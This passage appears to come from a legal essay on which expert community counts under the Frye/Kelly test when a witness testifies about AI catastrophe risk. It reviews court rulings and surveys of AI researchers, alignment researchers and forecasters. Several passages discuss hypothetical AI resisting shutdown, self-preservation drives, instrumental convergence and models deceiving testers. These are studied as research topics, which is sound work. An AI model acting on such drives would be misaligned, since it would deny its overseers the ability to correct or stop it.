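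*Williams* is narrower than it may sound. The court found that the trial judge was wrong to skip the hearing, but it never held the software's output inadmissible, as a legal commentary, *The New York Court of Appeals Returns* (2022), points out. The conviction stood because the other evidence was overwhelming. When a defendant in *People v Burrus* challenged the same two methods, the judge ordered a hearing, which ran from February to November 2022.

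Chief Judge DiFiore agreed in *Williams* that the trial judge should have held a hearing, but thought the majority had been unfair to the subcommittee and the commission, whose job was to check such methods. Two years later DiFiore wrote the New York Court of Appeals' majority opinion in *People v Wakefield* (2022). The software this time was TrueAllele, sold by Cybergenetics. The state police laboratory had examined DNA from the back of a murder victim's collar and put the chance of an unrelated person fitting the mixture at 1 in 1,088. TrueAllele calculated that the defendant was 170 quintillion times more likely than an unrelated person to have contributed to the mixture. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, had helped conduct most of the roughly 25 studies validating the program, and kept its source code secret.

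The majority upheld the trial judge's decision to admit the results after a full hearing at which the defense called no experts. Laboratories had run four of the studies without Perlin, scientific journals had published several others after peer review, and the federal standards agency NIST had used the program. The judges held that Perlin's involvement did not rule out general acceptance as a matter of law.

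Judge Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand, but only because of the other evidence. No independent scientist had been able to read the source code, and the state police laboratory, which ran two of the independent studies, had already spent time and money on adopting the program. Rivera called the majority's reliance on government agencies "a jarring turnabout" after *Williams*.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile, but the programs differed in who could test them. Outsiders could run TrueAllele on samples whose true contributors they knew, while nobody outside the medical examiner's office could try the Forensic Statistical Tool. On this reading, a developer's interest matters less when other people can check the results. Rivera answered that a program can appear reliable without anyone knowing whether it reaches its conclusions soundly. Outsiders can hardly check extinction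 probabilities this way, because there are no past cases with known answers, so the independence of the people vouching for the method matters more.

### Firearm comparison and the outside scientists

Firearm examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and shell casings, and some will testify that a particular gun fired a particular casing. In *People v Ross* (Bronx County Supreme Court, 2020), two defendants asked Judge Newbauer to exclude such testimony about casings from a crime scene and a gun from the car they had been in.

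According to Forensic Resources' *State of NY v. Mansell and Ross*, the judge looked beyond firearm examiners and defined the relevant community as forensic science, the methodology of scientific studies together with statistics, and psychology. This makes sense if the dispute is about how often examiners are wrong. Examiners know what the marks look like, but statisticians are better placed to say whether studies of examiners' accuracy prove anything, and psychologists study how people make visual judgments.

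The judge in *People v. Ross* then allowed testimony about class characteristics, the features that manufacturing leaves on every gun of a type, but not opinions that lacked adequate support in the wider field. The judge wrote that excluding experienced examiners entirely would be "farcical".

Two years later, in *NY v. Vasquez* (2022), another New York trial court was unimpressed by the outsiders whom the Bronx judge had heard. It noted that the supposed expert on research methodology was a law school dean whose scientific training was in psychiatry, and that the expert on study design and statistics was a psychologist who worked on child abuse witnesses and on how jurors react to evidence. The Bronx judge had also called a statistician and asked whether the studies were valid, which the *Vasquez* court thought was closer to the Daubert approach than to Frye's count of scientists' votes.

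These criticisms describe the opposite error from the one in *Reed*. A field drawn too broadly includes people who have never studied the question. Their doubts may mean only that they haven't looked, and their approval may be only courtesy toward colleagues. The error can favor either side. It may have helped the defendants in *Ross*, and Rivera thought something similar had helped the prosecution in *Wakefield*, where the majority counted a private organization that writes industry standards and agencies that had never seen the source code.

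A relevant community can include several disciplines. *King* named five, each related to speech. The disciplines in *Ross* were also reasonable choices if the argument was about error rates, but the people who represented them were a weakness. For each discipline someone proposes to add, it is worth asking which part of the method it can judge, and then whether the particular witness has read the studies and has the training to criticize them.

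### Predictions of reoffending

The closest precedent for a claim about the future is the Illinois Supreme Court's *In re Commitment of Stephen E. Simons* (2004). Illinois can keep sex offenders in custody for treatment after their prison terms if a mental disorder makes it substantially probable that they will commit more acts of sexual violence. Two psychologists testified that this was true of Simons. They had interviewed him, read his records and used actuarial tools, which score a person on known risk factors and show how often people with similar scores reoffended. The designers of one tool had followed 256 released offenders for six years. Simons's score of 13 put him in a group with an 88 percent chance of reoffending within that time.

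Simons argued that psychologists and psychiatrists had not generally accepted these tools, and two Illinois appeals courts had already disagreed on this. In *People v. Taylor* (2002), the judges acknowledged that many psychologists and psychiatrists used the tools, but considered them experimental, mainly because published, peer-reviewed studies of their validity were lacking. In *In re Detention of Erbe* (2003), the judges looked instead at professionals who assess sex offenders for risk, and found that they generally accepted the tools.

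The Illinois Supreme Court "emphatically" agreed with *Erbe*. It noted that experts in at least 19 other states relied on the tools, that several states required their use, and that experts for offenders used them too. It also cited many articles, including some by the tools' designers.

The court was careless about which field it meant. In one passage it described the tools as accepted by "professionals who assess sexually violent offenders", and in its conclusion by "the psychological and psychiatric communities", which is a different group. People who assess sex offenders for a living will naturally use the standard tools, so their acceptance is little evidence of what research psychologists think. The judges mentioned the risk that citing earlier rulings could become a "hollow ritual" if nobody had properly litigated the science, but were satisfied that courts in other states had done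 so. A judge who took *Williams* seriously would probably have wanted to hear more from people with no stake in the tools.

The trial judge had never held a hearing on acceptance, and Justice Freeman, dissenting, complained that the majority relied wholly on material the trial judge had not considered. Experts debated the tools in another Illinois case, *In re Detention of Bolton*. The witness who criticized the tools admitted that they were the best available, but said that evaluators were not necessarily using them accurately. A psychologist for the State replied that some evaluators used such tools in 14 of the 15 states with laws of this kind.

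Someone offering a probability of AI catastrophe could cite *Simons* because it lets people who make predictions professionally count as the field for their own methods. The court also listed a California appeals decision, *People v. Therrian* (2003), among those holding that the Frye test does not apply to risk-scoring tools. That holding would help a lawyer trying to keep a forecast outside the Kelly rule, since an 88 percent risk score looks at least as much like a test result as a panel's median does.

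But the tools were based on records of past offenders. One study that the psychologists used combined 51 earlier ones covering about 28,000 released sex offenders, so anyone could check how often people with given risk factors had reoffended. *Erbe* described the tools as ways of organizing historical data, like insurance tables. Nobody has historical data on human extinction by AI, so an opponent has good grounds for arguing that *Simons* and *Therrian* concern a different kind of prediction.

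### Four questions for a candidate group

The following list fits most of what the judges did and can be applied to any group a party proposes as the field, though no known court uses it.

1. Does its subject match the claim? Population geneticists were the right people to ask about the product rule because the rule depends on how genes spread through populations. If a claim has several steps, ask this about each step.
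2. Can its members evaluate the method? *Reed* requires enough training to understand the process and judge it, but not personal use of it. Prestige in a neighboring subject is not enough, as *Vasquez* shows.
3. Is it independent of the method's success? This covers careers and reputations as well as money. Nash had no product to sell.
4. Is it broad enough to contain critics? A useful check is whether someone who studied the method and decided it doesn't work would still belong to the group. Hollien would have remained a speech scientist, but a polygraph examiner who stops believing in polygraphs has to find another job.

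A group that fails either of the first two questions is no use for that claim, however independent it is. If it fails one of the others, the problem is easier to fix, because the judge can add informed outsiders. For example, a forecasting method's designers may understand it better than anyone, and they can be part of the field as long as it also includes other people.

Courts disagree most over how much weight to give people who know a technique from practice. Massachusetts gave them more weight in *Lykus*, and Illinois more or less treated them as the field in *Simons*, but Maryland refused to limit the field to them. New York has leaned both ways. Courts also disagree about what to do when several fields are relevant. New Jersey requires acceptance in every relevant field, and its court refused to treat one as more relevant than another. In *Simons*, the Illinois court named two professions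 but never considered them separately.

California trial judges have to follow their own supreme court, so *Kelly* and *Soto* count for more there than any of the out-of-state cases. In *Kelly*, the court allowed a field made up of the scientists most familiar with a technique, but it preferred a cross-section that includes opponents, and it distrusted witnesses who had built careers on the method. A party offering an AI catastrophe claim in California would do best to show acceptance both among the people who use its method and among informed outsiders, because if only the users accept the method, the judge has to choose between *Lykus* and *Reed*, and *Kelly* is closer to *Reed*.

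## Machine learning researchers and alignment researchers as the field

People who write about AI risk often appeal to "the field" without saying which one they mean. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. As evidence, it cites the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the heads of three AI companies, and a survey of conference authors. In the survey, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. A judge would have to ask which of these people belong to the relevant community, and even if the survey respondents were that community, 38 percent would be a minority.

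Machine learning researchers and alignment researchers are the obvious candidates. Many people belong to both groups, and the big AI companies employ both. But the two groups work on different problems, and their members often chose their work for different reasons, so the answers to the four questions about subject, competence, independence and critics differ for each group.

### Building AI and judging its dangers

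In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, tried to work out whose technical opinion should count when a decision can't wait for scientists to agree, a situation judges also face. They distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialty, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently without being able to do it. The standard example of interactional expertise is Collins himself, who studied physicists searching for gravitational waves until he could discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he still couldn't run their experiments or work through the mathematics.

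The distinction roughly matches the split between the voiceprint rulings. The Massachusetts court in *Lykus* preferred contributory expertise. Maryland's standard in *Reed* is closer to interactional expertise, although Collins and Evans would expect someone to spend a long time among the specialists before acquiring it.

Machine learning researchers have contributory expertise in building AI systems. They train models, measure how well they work and investigate why they fail. A claim about what more capable systems will do is partly a claim about training, so these researchers start with a large advantage over most outsiders in judging it. They are also numerous and have varied interests, and those who reject claims of catastrophe can go on publishing as before. The group therefore does very well on the fourth question, whether it is broad enough to contain critics.

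The objection is that building a system is a different job from studying how it might cause a catastrophe. Collins and Evans would leave a specialist dispute to its "core-set", the scientists deeply involved in experiments or theory that bear directly on it, who may number only a dozen. They write that other scientists have "nothing special to offer" as scientists outside their own specialties, and belong with the general public. On that view, an expert in image recognition has no more standing than a chemist on whether people could lose control of AI.

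That seems too harsh, since the image recognition expert at least knows how neural networks learn. Collins and Evans also based the idea of the core-set on obscure subjects such as gravitational waves, and they treat sciences that directly affect the public differently. They admit that scientists in a dispute often argue about who belongs to the core-set. Still, a conference paper on image recognition does not show that its author has thought about how people might lose control of an AI system.

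How a court words the question also changes who is an expert on it. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) calls the specialties that a decision requires its "target expertise". Its example is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, whose pastures the Chernobyl disaster contaminated. Government scientists treated the problem as one of isotopes' half-lives and how isotopes interact with soil and plants, so they saw no use for what the farmers knew. If they had asked about sheep farming on radioactive pastures, the farmers would have been experts. Similarly, how neural networks learn is a question for machine learning researchers, but asking what a system would do if its overseers could no longer correct it brings in alignment researchers.

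### What machine learning researchers worry about

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, about 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) and misinformation (9 percent) were all named more often.

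A lawyer trying to keep out testimony about catastrophe will quote the 3 percent, which does show that few AI researchers rank extinction as their greatest worry. But the question asked for only one worry, and someone who worries most about fake news may also accept that AI could cause human extinction. A lawyer on the other side can point out that the sample includes not only people who build AI but also scientists who apply it in other subjects, social scientists who study it, and 32 respondents who said that their job didn't involve AI at all.

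The responses about artificial general intelligence are more useful for choosing a field. About half of the respondents (51 percent) agreed that it is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. So some of the disagreement about catastrophe seems to come from disagreement about how far AI will advance. Machine learning researchers know more about this than most people, although they disagree about it themselves.

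### The two camps in Field's survey

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked more directly at what AI experts believe about catastrophe and how much alignment research they know. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the same Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. At most ten safety researchers responded, and probably only seven answered the main questions, since their average scores are all multiples of one seventh.

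Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of them bear closely on an AI catastrophe claim.

| Statement | Share of all respondents who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
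| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field found that the answers fell into two camps. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others were exaggerating the danger. They wanted general AI built sooner and knew less about alignment research. People in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives toward self-preservation and control.

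The 77 percent who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks come closest here to general acceptance, and agreement was high among academics and industry researchers too. But agreeing with that statement commits a person to very little. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that those risks are overstated. The statement about self-preservation is much closer to the principle that a witness would need for the possibility claim. The groups differed least on that statement, but about half of the respondents agreed with it, which is hard to call general acceptance.

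### Does unfamiliarity disqualify a respondent?

Many of these experts did not know the basic concepts of alignment research. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. The sample possibility claim uses the same principle without the technical name. In Field's survey, 63 percent of all respondents and 70 percent of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. A third of all respondents were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem itself. The paper's abstract reports that only 21 percent had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but the results show that 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

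The argument for a court to ignore people who don't know the idea they are judging is that someone who has never looked at a method can't have accepted or rejected it. This resembles the *Vasquez* court's complaint about experts from other disciplines. Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Among respondents who knew a good deal about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

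That comparison doesn't show whether familiarity or worry came first, since people who were already worried had more reason to read about oversight. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (0.23) with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, and it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

There are better reasons not to disqualify anyone. In the same survey, 43 percent of the experts were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine learning theory, and nobody would exclude them from the field. People can also grasp a principle without knowing its name, as the 51 percent who expected drives toward self-preservation presumably did. And a court that counted only people who had read the alignment literature would mostly be counting people who were interested enough to read it, which comes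 close to the trial judge's mistake in *Reed*.

It makes more sense to count respondents who are unfamiliar with a principle as having no opinion. An opponent shouldn't present their answers as evidence of opposition, but those answers don't help the party offering the testimony, which has to show acceptance. If most machine learning researchers have barely heard of a principle, no one can truthfully tell a court that they generally accept it. That party's lawyer then has to explain the principle to them and ask again, or argue that a narrower group is the field.

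Field ran a small test of whether explaining the concerns would change respondents' answers. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, then rated the nine statements again. The passages were Stuart Russell's summary of alignment fears, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a WIRED story about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

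Skeptics could take this as a sign that ignorance was not the problem. One respondent who had read a passage wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." But only 87 people reached that part of the survey, so each passage had about 20 readers, and reading it took less than five minutes. An experiment that small could have missed a fairly large effect.

### The selection argument

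Alignment researchers do best on the first two questions. They test whether models deceive people, and they study whether human supervision would still work on more capable systems. The control claim is about the state of their own research, so they are the contributory experts on it.

Problems arise with the other two questions, which concern independence and critics. People who think AI may kill everyone are far more likely to take up alignment research than people who dismiss the idea. A high average estimate of the danger among alignment researchers may therefore reflect only who joined the field, not anything they learned from the research.

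A comparison in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) suggests how strong this effect can be. Before hearing the speakers, the typical audience member put the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment at 40 to 60 percent. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the wording had changed slightly and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap probably reflects who decided to come.

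Surveys of people who work on AI risk also show high estimates, though none is quite what a court would want. In February 2026, the organizers of a small summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom let them publish their answers. The median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. The organizers warned that their sample probably leaned toward people who already thought the risks deserved attention. The question did not mention AI, so it covered extinction from any cause. It also combined two outcomes, and one respondent put extinction alone below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

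An older survey, from May 2021, went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 responded. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Answers ranged from about 2 to 96 percent. A future could be drastically worse even if everyone survived, so the 30 percent is not an extinction probability, although people have often quoted it as a forecast of doom. Neither survey sampled only alignment researchers, and neither asked specifically about extinction caused by AI.

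Alignment researchers can reasonably reply to the selection argument that every specialty selects people who think its subject matters. Few people would spend a career studying earthquakes if they thought earthquakes were harmless. In *Soto*, the California Supreme Court didn't dismiss population geneticists for being interested in genetics. If interest in a subject disqualified people, courts could consult only those who had never cared about it.

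The reply works against the crude version of the argument, but caring about a subject is different from having already answered the question before the court. A geneticist's interest in populations doesn't decide whether two genetic markers are independent. In contrast, someone who joined alignment research because they thought AI would probably kill everyone had taken a position on the number claim before starting work. Earthquake scientists can also correct their mistakes by watching earthquakes, but there are no past cases of AI extinction to learn from.

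Selection distorts the control claim less. Someone might enter the field because they believe the problem is solvable, and they would have good reason to announce a solution. If such people still report that they have no reliable method, their motives for entering the field don't explain that report very well.

As for critics, alignment research seems to fall somewhere between speech science and polygraph examination. Someone who studies alignment and concludes that it is easy has less reason to stay, though the low answers in both surveys show that some people with modest estimates do stay. People at the 2026 summit also leaned slightly toward the community spending less of its resources on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, a small sign that they can vote against their own central concern. Nearly all of that lean came from people who expected general AI to arrive later.

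### Telling selection from learning

The dispute between selection and learning is testable. If selection explains alignment researchers' worry, their risk estimates should be high on their first day and stay about the same. If learning explains it, their estimates should change as they study, and people who start with different estimates should end up closer together.

The simplest test would be to ask everyone entering a training program how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction, and to ask them again every year, even if they leave. A count of current researchers would miss anyone who studied the subject and rejected it, as Henry Hollien did with voiceprints.

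A better test would use a program with more good applicants than places. The people it narrowly rejects are presumably about as worried as the people it narrowly accepts, so a difference in worry between the groups two years later would come mostly from doing the work. The most convincing and most expensive test would be to pay skeptical machine learning researchers to spend several months on the alignment literature. Field's five-minute passages were a very small step in that direction. Little other evidence of this kind exists outside forecasting tournaments, in which worried and unworried people have argued over their forecasts.

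Even a clear change of view would leave some doubt, because a person who spends a year among worried colleagues may simply pick up the worry. This can happen in any science if, as Collins and colleagues hold, specialists acquire their judgment through socialization into a community. Still, that possibility is a reason to prefer arguments that also persuade people outside the community.

In a trial, the most practical evidence may be the witness's own history. It is harder to attribute an expert's view to selection if they changed their mind, whether they became worried or stopped being worried, and can explain which findings persuaded them.

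### Company researchers and academics

Selection affects machine learning researchers too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. They were asked about the automation of AI research and whether it could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems in an accelerating cycle. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

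They disagreed about how to get there. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. All those at leading companies reported regular discussions of the subject at work, but one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even thought about it.

One explanation is that company researchers know more. A former company researcher described seeing the objections of two years earlier turn out to be false, and then seeing the same thing happen again. Another explanation is culture. A professor remarked that academics who don't criticize an idea look as though they don't know enough. Some participants also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which is the selection argument applied to the people who build AI.

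In the interviews, the people closest to the technology were the most confident about where it was going. This does not fit easily with a well-known idea in the sociology of science, that "distance lends enchantment". According to Collins and Evans, scientists closest to a dispute stay uncertain longest because they keep hearing counterarguments, while outsiders who hear only summaries become sure too early. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey does fit this pattern.

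A possible reason is that company researchers work closely with the technology but not with its critics. Participants generally said that their colleagues shared their views. Company researchers are therefore valuable witnesses on what unreleased systems do, but their views are weak evidence of what a wider community accepts. If nobody outside the company can examine the system, the researchers' testimony has the same problem as the DNA software in *Williams*.

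Lawyers shouldn't use the interviews to measure how common a view is. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts and recommendations, and Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus. Views may also have changed since the interviews. Field warned in the earlier survey that data on opinions about AI can go out of date within a few years.

### Money and careers

The concern about self-validation also makes sense outside court. According to Collins and colleagues, someone who can't follow the science can still reasonably discount researchers who turn out to be paid by the tobacco or oil industry.

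AI company staff who own shares in their employer have a reason to play down catastrophe, because frightened customers and strict regulators would lower the value of those shares. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But the same interest can also lead staff to play up catastrophe. Some of the more skeptical people whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that companies exaggerate what their systems will be able to do because they have to impress investors. A warning that a system could end the world can attract investors because it implies that the system is very powerful.

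This makes statements by the heads of AI companies hard to interpret. As *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned a chance of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 percent and have kept building AI. People are usually easier to believe when they admit something that hurts their own business, but it is unclear whether this admission does.

Alignment researchers also have interests. Many depend on grants or salaries from people who consider AI dangerous, and a researcher who concluded that the danger was small would weaken the case for their own funding. They usually have no product to sell, but under *Kelly* a career can be a sufficient interest. Those employed by AI companies may have both a career interest and a commercial one.

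Academics outside both worlds also face pressures that favor skepticism, at least in public. One company researcher said that people in universities avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. A doctoral student said that raising it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Every group has interests, so a judge should look for agreement among people whose interests conflict. If company researchers who own shares and safety researchers funded by grants both accept that no reliable method of control exists, self-interest is a poor explanation for their agreement. Agreement within only one of these groups is weaker evidence. A survey for use in court should therefore ask respondents who pays them and whether they own shares in an AI company, and report the answers separately for each group.

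### Which claims each group can judge

Machine learning researchers and alignment researchers can together cover more than half of an AI catastrophe claim, but neither group is the right field for all of it.

| Claim | Machine learning researchers | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior: current systems sometimes act dangerously | Yes, and they can check the tests independently | Yes, and they design many of the tests |
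| Control: no reliable method exists for much more capable systems | Yes, if they know the research | Yes, but a court should also hear from informed outsiders |
| Possibility: AI could cause a catastrophe | The technical steps only | The technical steps only |
| Number: the chance is some percentage | No special competence | No special competence, and the most exposed to selection |
| Method: the way of producing the number is reliable | No, unless they also study prediction | No, unless they also study prediction |

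For the control claim and the technical steps of the possibility claim, the best field combines researchers who publish on the behavior or control of advanced AI systems with other machine learning researchers who have studied that work closely enough to criticize it. This field includes skeptics outside alignment research who have read the arguments and rejected them, but it excludes machine learning researchers whose only qualification is work on a topic such as image recognition. It fits both *Kelly* and *Reed*.

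The possibility claim also depends on questions that neither group is trained to assess, such as how institutions behave in an emergency. A system that resists being shut down causes a catastrophe only if governments, companies and ordinary people fail to stop it. Under the approach in *Nieves*, the party offering the testimony might also have to show acceptance among people who study how institutions behave in emergencies.

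The number and method claims are even further from what either group does. Neither training a neural network nor testing one for deception teaches anyone how to put a percentage on an event that has never happened. Even a leading researcher who answers "20 percent" is stepping outside their specialty. Estimating chances and judging rare disasters are different skills from theirs, and other people claim to have them.

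## Forecasters and risk scholars as the field

Forecasters and risk scholars both claim to be better than AI researchers at judging how likely an unprecedented event is. Forecasters practice on elections, wars and prices, and find out later whether they were right. Risk scholars study disasters that rarely or never happen.

### The case for a track record

A single probability is almost impossible to prove wrong, because if an event given a 10 percent chance happens, the forecaster may just have been unlucky. But researchers can score several hundred probabilities by checking, for example, whether events given a 10 percent chance happened about one time in ten. The scores separate people who know how uncertain they are from people who only sound confident. Machine learning and alignment researchers don't usually have such scores.

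The psychologist Philip Tetlock first identified superforecasters in forecasting tournaments that the US government funded. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said the tournaments had shown that ordinary people could match or beat experts in some domains. Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which produced most of the evidence on how forecasters see AI risk.

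A judge might like this credential because it is a measured error rate and doesn't depend on what the forecaster thinks of AI. It also weakens the selection argument, since few people start forecasting elections out of worry about AI.

Superforecasters earned their scores on other questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics, over periods of up to about two years. They answered many similar questions and could learn from their mistakes. Human extinction by 2100 is a single event, decades away, and if it happens, no one will be alive to score the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, reporting the AI results of the institute's 2022 tournament, concede that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates or to events unlike past ones. The court in *Vasquez* similarly objected to witnesses whose real expertise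 lay in a neighboring subject.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. The organizers then merged the groups, and participants debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

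The organizers offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They also wanted to reward accurate forecasts, but they couldn't check forecasts for 2100 in time to pay bonuses. For dates after 2030, they therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and scored higher the closer they came.

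| Median forecast | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Neither question covered a permanent loss of human control that leaves most people alive, which is one of the outcomes many people worry about.

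A track record can't easily show which group is right, because there is only one event to judge them on. Suppose there were a hundred separate events, each about as likely as AI extinction. If the 0.38 percent estimate were right, we would expect none of them to happen, or possibly one. If the 3 percent estimate were right, we would expect about three, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5 percent. It would therefore take something like a hundred comparable events to tell the two forecasters apart with any confidence.

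Reciprocal scoring doesn't solve this, because it measures how well people know what others think, and a community's views can be easy to predict and still wrong. The skill is useful in court, though, because the first part of the Kelly rule concerns what a community accepts. Someone with a high reciprocal score has at least shown they can describe other people's views, which Lieutenant Nash never did for voiceprints.

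People with higher reciprocal scores also tended to give lower risk estimates. The five best-scoring AI experts gave a median risk of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, below the superforecasters' figure. But five people is a tiny sample, and the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar acknowledge that superforecasters may simply be a small social circle who have talked about forecasts a lot.

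The expert group also has a selection problem. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern. One reader added that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the remaining experts may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

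There are two replies to an opponent who quotes the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent human extinction, so the superforecasters' low estimate did not mean they dismissed the risk. The forecasts also stopped on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they record what people thought before most of them had talked to a capable AI system.

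### What happened to the short-range predictions

Some of the tournament's questions had answers by 2025. The institute checked 38 of them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published that September.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, including that one, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. But both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which turned out to be much more expensive than they expected.

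The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which gives some support to the panel method over short periods.

This considerably weakens the case for preferring superforecasters. They have a measured record, but on these questions they were no more accurate than the experts, and on AI they were less accurate. Short-run accuracy also doesn't help in deciding whose extinction estimate to believe, because the institute found almost no correlation between it and a person's view of long-run risk.

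The forecasting record doesn't vindicate people who worry about an AI catastrophe either. Underestimating AI's progress in mathematics is different from underestimating its dangers, and forecasters have also overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a benchmark on which AI did worse that year than forecasters had expected.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

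In November 2025 the institute launched a three-year panel that answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents it as a way to map the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. Superforecasters also take part. For a court, the panel has the advantage that its answers are current and that some of the same people answer the same questions more than once.

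Experts and superforecasters now nearly agree on how far AI will go. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which panelists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who had answered the same question the year before, the experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

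The next survey, from May 19 to June 10, asked about catastrophe. The question was whether AI would directly cause the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and panelists answered it for two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. These are the median expert's answers in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

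| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

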